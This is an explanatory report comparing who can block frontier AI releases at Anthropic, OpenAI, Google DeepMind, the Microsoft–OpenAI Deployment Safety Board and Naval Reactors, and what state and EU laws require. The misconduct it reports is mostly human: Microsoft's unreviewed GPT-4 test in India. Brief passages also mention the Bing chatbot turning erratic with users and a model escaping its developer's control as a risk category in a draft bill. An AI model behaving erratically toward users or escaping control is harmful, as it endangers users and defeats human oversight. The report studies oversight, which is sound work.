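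### Has a council ever held back a model?

There is no public record of any of these councils refusing, delaying or changing a model. In August, Fortune reported stalled models and missed deadlines at the lab, but a model can be late for many reasons unrelated to safety.

The best-documented clearance is that of Gemini 3, which Google released under the September 2025 version of the framework. Google tested the model against its thresholds and let outsiders, among them the UK AI Security Institute, try it before the release. Apollo Research and other independent evaluators also assessed the model. Google then published a report on why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". In the progress report, Google attributes the decision to the company. The Launch Review forum presumably approved the release, since that is its job, but a council could have asked for changes first without anyone outside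 knowing.

The councils also depend on the staff who prepare their evidence, and Google has moved many of these people twice. In April 2024 it brought responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 it decided to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from the lab to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. Some staff feared the move would make the team less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

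A team outside the lab might find it easier to criticise the lab's models. But a department that represents Google to governments has reasons to prefer good news, and reviewers who work apart from the developers may learn of problems late. Google could reduce both risks by giving the councils the right to see the raw test results.

Employees might fill the gaps in the record, but in November Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that staff at the lab in London were frustrated by legally binding restrictions on what they could say in public. Outsiders learned of the two delays at OpenAI through testimony in a lawsuit. Google could provide better information without a lawsuit if its reports on new models named the body that cleared each model, gave the date and any conditions, and disclosed whether anyone had first refused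 approval and who reversed the refusal.

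## What power did the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board have?

Outsiders know little about the rules of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) but a good deal about how people bypassed it. It is the only body in this comparison shared by two companies, and clearing a model probably required both to agree. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's clearance and apparently faced no consequences.

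### How a model reached the board

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019, and OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's computers. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required such a review. Microsoft (2023) described these processes in a statement on 26 October for that year's AI safety summit in Britain.

A model went to the board for review if it reached a capability threshold the companies had agreed on. The review was due before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which means building it into a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. Staff prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and in some cases the work of outside evaluators. The review also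 included a search for capabilities nobody had yet noticed.

In its own later review of the finished product, Microsoft could add safeguards and test whether they worked. Difficult questions could go to its Responsible AI Council, led by company president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott.

In its account of the board, Microsoft didn't name the members, say how many came from each company, give the thresholds or explain how the board made decisions. It described a "trigger to review", and a duty to review a model is weaker than a duty to get permission for it.

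People at both companies, however, described the board as giving or withholding approval. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that a "predecessor" of the board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release, in early 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement, which dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved particular features. Approval therefore most likely required both companies' consent, but neither Shaw's remark nor Microsoft's statement covers what happened if they disagreed.

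A deadlock would probably have hurt OpenAI more. Microsoft could hold back Bing through its own product review. OpenAI's main leverage was refusing to share a model, but it had already shared its next one with Microsoft in the summer of 2022.

### The test in India

Microsoft quietly put GPT-4 into Bing in India in 2022 without the Deployment Safety Board's clearance and without telling users, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as reported in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the release informally after an OpenAI board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

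Parts of this story had been public for more than three years. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft announced its new Bing chatbot, users found old posts on a Microsoft forum from people in India who had already tried it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the public test to November 2022 and reported complaints that the chatbot became erratic in long conversations. Semafor reported that one early tester thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and that the customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what the tester was talking about.

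Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, at first tweeted that the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". A year of testing would have started well before GPT-4 existed, so readers couldn't tell from the forum posts alone which model the Indian users had used. Nothing in the posts indicated that a safety board should have reviewed it.

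Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made that connection in June 2024. In the *New York Times* report, which the NZ Herald carried, he recalled being told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval for the test. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. His account was partly second-hand, and the newspaper attributed the claim about GPT-4 to what "some OpenAI employees believed".

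Shaw denied it, telling the newspaper that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited the denial when it warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations, and described the India claim as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper's article.

Microsoft then changed its account, probably almost two years before the *New Yorker* article came out, although Madhyamam reported that the company confirmed the test after the article. The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted a later version of the *New York Times* text, in which Shaw "initially denied" the claims. The newspaper would be unlikely to add "initially" if Microsoft still stood by the denial.

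Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, confirmed in testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't think the model itself posed a great risk, but she worried about the precedent because OpenAI needed safety processes that it knew people were following reliably.

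The bypass is therefore well established, but how much OpenAI knew is much less clear. Madhyamam reported both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership didn't hear of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who didn't tell leadership. Madhyamam may also have confused advice about the India test with a warning about the main Bing launch in February 2023. Before that launch, OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

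Whether Altman knew about the India test matters because OpenAI's directors later counted it against him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board of directors. If he knew, he withheld a breach of a safety rule from his supervisors. If he didn't, the company had no reliable way of learning that Microsoft had deployed OpenAI's most powerful model, which is arguably a worse problem for a safety board.

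### Which GPT-4 features had the board approved?

According to Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Farrow's version, in which Toner asked for the paperwork, is broadly the same.

Toner herself made a more general claim in May 2024, saying that Altman had misinformed the directors about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). According to Windows Central, OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations against Altman, though it is unclear whether these included the claim about the three features. OpenAI could also point to the law firm WilmerHale's independent review of Altman's dismissal, which ruled out product safety as the cause (Fortune, March 2024).

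WilmerHale's finding is more compatible with Toner's account than it may seem. The firm blamed a loss of trust, and wrong information about safety approvals is a good reason to lose trust, even for a director who considers the product safe. Altman may also have made the statement innocently, through carelessness or because he thought one approval covered all three features.

The other two features are the closest thing to evidence that the board ever withheld approval. But its members may still have been considering them, or nobody may have submitted them. Even so, the board's records were good enough for a director to check the chief executive's statement. OpenAI's directors had no equivalent record for the India test, because Microsoft never brought it to the safety board.

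### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

A year later, the dispute was over whether a model had to go to the board at all. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer during the dispute, testified about it by video at the Musk trial. She said Altman had claimed that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's.

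When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The *New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati's quoted testimony covers only what Altman said before the release, so it does not establish the claim by Musk's lawyer that the model was released without review. It is unclear whether the model eventually went to the board.

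Murati was under oath and had checked with the person whose opinion Altman was citing, so her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak. It is still one person's account of a private disagreement, and Altman and Kwon may have understood the same legal advice differently. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict didn't settle who was right about the review.

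An exemption may have been reasonable. If GPT-4 Turbo was no more capable than GPT-4, which the board had already reviewed, a second full review might have added little. But according to Murati, OpenAI's executives and lawyers decided that the model fell outside the board's remit. The board itself, or at least its Microsoft members, would have been a better judge of that, because OpenAI wanted to release the model.

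### Why the joint veto failed

Microsoft and OpenAI had no third party to block a release that only one of them had approved. Once Microsoft had the model, it could put it into Bing using its own engineers and servers. The board could protect the public only if Microsoft chose to ask for its approval, and Microsoft had little reason to ask if it expected no consequences for going ahead.

On Kokotajlo's account, Microsoft faced no consequences for the test. The board learned of the test and let the wider launch continue. OpenAI could have threatened to withhold its next model, but it was training that model on Microsoft's computers and depended on Microsoft's investment. A public complaint would have embarrassed both companies. OpenAI's directors could have demanded an explanation, but they heard about the test by chance.

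The board's job was to review models before their first release, and the test in India gave an unreleased model to members of the public who didn't know they were trying one. Microsoft could argue that the test was a precaution, since it listed an "incremental release strategy" among its safeguards for Bing and a trial in one country is a smaller risk than a worldwide launch. But if a company can avoid a review by describing a release as a test, the launches that look most cautious will go unreviewed. The companies could have closed this gap by defining a release as any use by people outside the two firms.

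The India test and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute involve different weaknesses. In India, Microsoft was able to go ahead on its own. With GPT-4 Turbo, if Murati is right, Altman tried to skip the review by telling a colleague that the lawyers had waived it. A contract could address both weaknesses by letting OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to any model deployed without clearance, and by requiring both companies to agree in writing before a model skipped the review. OpenAI would also have to be willing to cut off its largest partner.

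The joint board was still useful because it gave OpenAI's models a second set of reviewers whom Altman couldn't dismiss, which OpenAI's own advisory group can't offer. Microsoft's reviewers also had a reason to be careful, because a badly behaved model released under Microsoft's brand would embarrass the company. But both companies made money from the same launches, so neither could reliably check the other when both were equally eager to release.

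### Does the board still exist?

It is unclear whether the board still exists. In September 2025 the two companies signed a non-binding memorandum on the future of their partnership. As summarised in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI and Microsoft sign non-binding MOU to advance AI safety and tools* (2025), it referred to a "shared commitment to safety", which is consistent with either keeping the board or closing it.

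A binding agreement followed on 28 October, the day after OpenAI's settlement with California. It extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so there would still be plenty to review jointly. OpenAI's safety committee now has a right of approval, but only over OpenAI's actions. The committee could presumably stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a dangerous model. It would have much less control over how Microsoft used a model it already had, which was the problem in India.

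In 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give government institutes in the United States and Britain access to their frontier models for testing before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The institutes don't profit from a launch, as Microsoft and OpenAI both did, but like the board, they depend on a company to bring them the model before it reaches the public.

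## Does any law require an AI company to give someone the power to say no?

No AI law in force requires a company to give a safety officer or committee a veto over its models. Three American states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which may make an existing veto enforceable but doesn't create one. The European Union asks more of companies on independence and resources, and its regulators can take a model off the market. The order and statute behind Naval Reactors go much further than any of these laws, because they assign powers to a named official.

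### What the three states require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It followed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the new bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the old one. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

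*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. Two of them concern who decides. The company must explain how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and what internal governance practices it uses to carry out the framework. It could meet these requirements with a committee that can refuse a launch or with a group that only advises the chief executive. It doesn't have to name a responsible officer, make reviewers independent or give them a budget.

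The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same list, but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

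New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, its addresses and three contacts for the state's questions. Although the rule resembles a licence, the act doesn't let officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule.

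Illinois comes closest to checking whether a company's safety officer has any power. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors must assess a company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement.

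The company doesn't have to empower anyone, but it must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, must see unredacted documents and can't accept a fee that depends on the findings. A thorough auditor could therefore settle questions that Anthropic's policy leaves open, such as who can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer, though a less thorough one might accept a senior job title as proof of empowerment.

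### Can a company be punished for ignoring its own safety officer?

State law may require this, because California, New York and Illinois all penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

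If Anthropic's chief executive released a model without the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, the attorney general could sue Anthropic for skipping a step it had promised to take, provided the Responsible Scaling Policy counted as the company's legal framework. The same rule would give OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group little power, because OpenAI's framework already lets leadership decide without the group. At Google, the attorney general would have to show that whoever accepted the risk was not the "appropriate governance function", which would be hard because Google hasn't named one.

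The states therefore enforce whatever process a company chooses to write down, and a vague process is harder to violate. A company that promises not to release a model without a named officer's approval takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though a vague framework might also draw criticism from customers and auditors.

A company may also have some choice over which of its documents is legally binding. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, so breaking its separate Preparedness Framework might not violate those rules. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was an early attempt to use the Californian rule.

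Companies can also change the frameworks they have to follow. All three states require a company to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but none requires the company to wait before acting on the change. A company could remove an officer's right of approval on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework three weeks later. Anthropic's board would have to approve the change first, but only because Anthropic's own policy requires it.

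Two other rules make it harder to bypass the officer quietly. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complied, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A company that announced an approval the officer had never given would break this second rule even if the model turned out to be harmless.

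Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. An officer whom the chief executive has overruled can't use these laws to ask a court to halt the launch. The fines are tiny for companies that raise billions of dollars, so bad publicity and the risk of further legislation probably matter more.

The laws also exclude some releases and harms. The frameworks need only address catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company that ran a public trial like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India might argue that it was evaluating the model and didn't yet owe the public a report.

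### Protection for the person who objects

California protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include any safety officer. A company can't retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to a journalist.

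Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. This is the strongest protection for a safety officer in any of the three state laws, but it protects only the officer's job and doesn't let them stop a launch.

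The Californian act doesn't mention an officer who refuses to approve a model. If the officer told the chief executive why the model was dangerous, that explanation might count as a protected report to a manager. An officer who refused without giving reasons, or whose concern was about something less serious than a catastrophic risk, would have a weaker claim to protection.

Illinois has a similar ban on retaliation, but its AI law doesn't include California's special rules on proof and court orders. New York's AI law has no whistleblower section. California and Illinois require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A board could learn from these reports that executives had pushed a safety officer aside, although a quarterly report might arrive long after the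 launch.

### Europe's rules on independence

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could do serious damage across society, but it doesn't require a safety officer with a veto. The details of these duties are in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed.

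Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first fix the problem, which may mean withholding or recalling the model. This is a duty to stop, but the company makes the judgement and chooses which of its people take part in it.

The code describes how to divide the work in much more detail than the state laws do. A company can meet the code's standard by giving oversight to a board committee or another independent body. It must also make at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive can't also run research or product development. The company promises to give these people adequate staff, money, computing power and information.

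Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer while he was its chief science officer, would not fit the monitoring role. That doesn't mean Anthropic is breaking the code, because it could give the role to someone else or try to show that a different arrangement works as well.

A signatory must send its framework, and any update, to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, and fine the company if it refuses.

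| Law | Who is responsible inside the company | Can regulators stop a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company chooses | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company chooses, and gives the state three contacts | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company chooses, and auditors assess the person's power from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
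| EU AI Act and its code | Under the code, an independent oversight body and a separate senior executive, or an equivalent | Yes, the Commission can | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

Outside these laws, California's attorney general secured an agreement that gives OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt releases, but it doesn't apply to any other company.

### The federal bills of 2026

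In the United States, the debate in autumn 2026 was mostly about whether the federal government should be able to block a model. The main bill in Congress was the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

Both bills would make outside evaluators check companies' models and practices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model's release or use. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same casualty or damage threshold as California's law, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.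 No other agency could suspend a model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours but couldn't stop the launch. The department would then have to make its own case to a judge. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the evaluator or the department, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of failing to block it.

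Critics had two other main complaints. The first was that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The second was that Anthropic's draft would override the three state laws on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would largely do the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

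There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can block models on its own authority can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft after becoming such a target. But if the harm must be imminent and the court gives no weight to the evaluators' judgement, the government may be unable to prove its case before the release. Overriding state law would also remove Illinois's audit of whether safety officers have any power, unless Congress added a similar audit to the federal bill. Hashim thinks some parts of the draft are better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and automated AI research.

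Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few offices that had asked to see them that way, and left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing AI development were so new. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and thought it addressed details but missed the central problem.

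In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei again asked Congress to regulate all frontier companies. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A week later Amodei answered critics in a long post on X (凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026, in Chinese). He conceded that the clause overriding state laws had been too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as a complete bill.

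Amodei denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He promised to support mandatory tests and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and rules that could delay or block a release over a serious safety risk. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He accepted that people might still disagree about how to carry out these measures, presumably including whether the government would need a judge's permission to block a model.

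## If a safety body objects to a launch, what happens next in each organisation?

No AI law in force gives a safety officer a veto, so the outcome of a dispute over a launch depends mainly on each organisation's own rules. Applying those rules to one case shows most clearly how they differ.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in ten days. Its safety staff find that the model significantly helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company has built a filter to block such requests, but nobody has tested whether users can get around it. A competitor has just released a similar model, and the sales team wants to launch on time. At Naval Reactors, the nearest equivalent is a submarine with a new reactor core, an unexplained test result and a fixed sailing date. Assume also that the finding reaches the right people promptly, although the history of the joint board shows it might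 not.

### Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Officer would have a good argument for refusing. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic promises that filters for such models will be at least as robust as its first generation of filters, and nobody can tell whether an untested filter meets that standard.

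At Anthropic, the launch needs the officer's approval. The company has no published rule on what happens if the officer doesn't answer, but a decision that needs approval normally waits for it. It also hasn't published who hears a dispute between the officer and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or whether he can launch anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision only after it is made.

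However, Amodei might argue that the launch adds little danger because an attacker could use the competitor's model instead. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If the company thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies even partly on this argument, its Risk Report must include a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors' and state how much weight the company gave that comparison. The report must also cover the benefits of going ahead and what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

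The officer's best option is probably to rule that this argument plays a major role in the decision. The board and the trust must then also approve the decision, so the disagreement no longer stays between the two executives. Amodei could try to avoid this by relying on a different argument, such as the model's value to medical researchers or his confidence in the filter.

The ten-day deadline exposes a gap in this clause. The board and the trust approve Risk Reports rather than launches, and the next report might be months away. The policy doesn't require them to approve the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes with a significantly more capable model. The sensible reading is that they must approve the reasoning before release, but Anthropic has no published rule that settles this.

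Anthropic's other promises about competitors wouldn't help the officer much. Its commitments to delay concern automated research, so the biological finding alone wouldn't trigger them. If the competitor had a much better filter that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it, but wouldn't necessarily have to delay.

If Amodei launched the model over the officer's objection, the policy wouldn't require a record of the objection. Anthropic would eventually have to explain in a Risk Report why the model's benefits justified its risks, but it could leave out the officer's disagreement. Anthropic has no published rule on removing the officer, before or after the launch.

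### OpenAI

At OpenAI the finding would go first to the Safety Advisory Group. A model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat has what OpenAI calls High capability, and needs adequate safeguards before release. Staff must choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and set a level it has to reach, so the group could hardly approve an untested filter. It would probably ask for more testing or recommend releasing the model only to vetted users.

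The competitor's launch could weaken the group's advice. OpenAI would struggle to use its formal rule on lowering safeguards, because it couldn't easily show that an untested filter was more protective than the competitor's. However, when the group judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The same filter might therefore look adequate once a competitor had released a similar model, even if the standard hadn't formally changed.

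Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate then makes the decision and can go ahead even if the group says nothing. OpenAI would have a record of the group's reasoning, and it promises to publish the reasons for its decision on a major release, with redactions where necessary. Its legal-compliance framework also commits it to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. None of these rules requires OpenAI to disclose that Altman rejected the group's advice. Leadership can decline to reappoint a member who objected, but OpenAI has no published rule on removing one mid-term.

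OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still stop the launch. OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee would have a right of approval, which suggests that the model should wait if the committee says nothing. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that would confirm this. It also has no published rule that the advisory group's objections must go to the committee. The committee can demand reports, but someone has to tell it about the dispute.

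Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, described this power more cautiously in November 2025, when he told Fortune that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A company can refuse a request, but California's agreement lets the committee require a halt. Months before that agreement, OpenAI had already said the committee had the authority to delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. In the ten-day case, the committee would do best to require in writing that the company test the filter before launch.

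The foundation's full board might be able to overrule the committee, and could replace Kolter. OpenAI has published no rule that requires a record of either step. The public might not hear about the dispute for a long time. In the same interview, Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He revealed the two formal requests for delay only six months later, when he testified in court.

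### Google DeepMind

Google would have to obtain a decision from "the appropriate governance function" before releasing the model outside the company. Under this wording, Google couldn't launch until the reviewers answered. But Google hasn't said publicly which body would review this model, so outsiders can't tell who would have to sign off.

The reviewers could allow a small release to trusted testers while staff tested the filter, or take account of the competitor's model without anyone else's approval. If they refused to approve the launch, the dispute would go through "escalation procedures". Google has published no rule on who hears the dispute, whether the launch stops in the meantime, who can overrule the reviewers, whether anyone must record an override, or how Google can remove an objector.

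### The Microsoft–OpenAI board

If OpenAI had built the model and Microsoft wanted to put it in a product, the Deployment Safety Board would probably review it too, provided the board still exists. Both companies would probably have to agree, so an objection from either should hold up the launch. But they have no published rule on what happens if one side doesn't respond or the two sides deadlock, whether an objection can be overruled, what records are kept, or how members can be removed.

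The competitor's model would put pressure on both OpenAI and Microsoft. If OpenAI's reviewers objected to a model Microsoft already had, Microsoft could launch it from its own servers, much as it did in India in 2022.

### Naval Reactors

The submarine would have to wait until the director certified the new core. The director could order more tests or, because the director also sets operating procedures, let the submarine sail under tighter limits. A rival navy's new submarine might make the sailing date more urgent, but the executive order has no clause that relaxes safety standards in response.

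A fleet commander who needed the submarine could complain to the Chief of Naval Operations, the director's superior in the Navy. The director could take the matter directly to the Navy and Energy secretaries. Either secretary might try to overrule the director, and the president could settle the dispute. The order has no procedure for handling such a dispute and doesn't require anyone to record an override.

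The secretaries could remove the director if both agreed, but someone would still have to certify the core. Confirming a permanent successor could take months, so an acting director would probably face the same unexplained result and might not want to sign either.

### The six bodies side by side

| Body | Advises or blocks | Who can overrule it | Who appoints and removes | Fixed term | Who can change its powers | Legal basis | Recorded use |
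|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Probably blocks, through joint approval with the chief executive | No published rule | No published rule | None published | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Company policy, possibly enforceable under state law | No public refusal |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | The chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI's leadership appoints; no published rule on mid-term removal | One year, renewable | OpenAI's leadership | Company policy | No public dispute with leadership |
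| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Blocks | Possibly the foundation's full board | The foundation's board | None | The foundation's board, with notice to California | Agreement with California's attorney general | Two formal requests for delay, with no pushback |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Unclear; an unnamed body can block | No published rule; probably Google's management | No published rule | None published | Google | Company policy | No public refusal |
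| Deployment Safety Board | Probably joint approval | No published rule | No published rule | None published | Microsoft and OpenAI | Unpublished arrangement between the companies | Reviewed GPT-4; Microsoft bypassed it in India |
| Director of Naval Reactors | Decides and blocks | The director's superiors, up to the president | The two secretaries, with the president's approval to appoint | Eight years, unless both secretaries change it | Congress | Executive order that a statute keeps in force | Hyman Rickover kept reactor shielding in 1957; 34 operators removed in 2014 |

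The committee and the naval director are the only two with a clear power to block that rests on more than company policy.

### Can the organisations afford to say no?

A right to refuse a launch is of little use if the company can't afford the delay. Two days after Anthropic filed for its IPO, Sharma asked investors to imagine a finance chief who "sees a hole opening in the quarter" because the safety team wants more testing. Sharma proposed that boards check for authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for bypassing the rules.

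Sharma wants each company to specify who can pause, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work resumes, and who can authorise an override. None does all of this. Only OpenAI names anyone who can override a safety body, and that rule covers the advisory group, not the committee. The committee's power to halt a release isn't tied to particular evidence either.

Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model a 90-day delay to test whether the company has the money for one. The model should cover computing bills, obligations to customers, cash, forecasts to investors and staff pay. Sharma calls 90 days a stress test, not a universal standard. It is unclear whether any of the companies does this.

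Anthropic would owe roughly $17 billion during a 90-day delay if its contractual commitments for the year fall due evenly. That is around 15 per cent of what it kept from its share sales, and the company would go on earning money from its existing models. It could therefore survive the delay, though a missed forecast might still hurt its share price and put pressure on the officer.

OpenAI's largest training run was paused for ten days in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring introduced afterwards adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, so safety measures can keep costing money after a pause ends.

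The pressure may grow as OpenAI prepares for its IPO, reportedly due in 2027 or sooner. When OpenAI paused its work in August, Axios noted that the pause could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both were preparing for IPOs. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the IPO. Google can probably sustain a delay most easily, because its parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising. Naval Reactors doesn't lose sales when a submarine sails late, but the Navy loses the use of the submarine.

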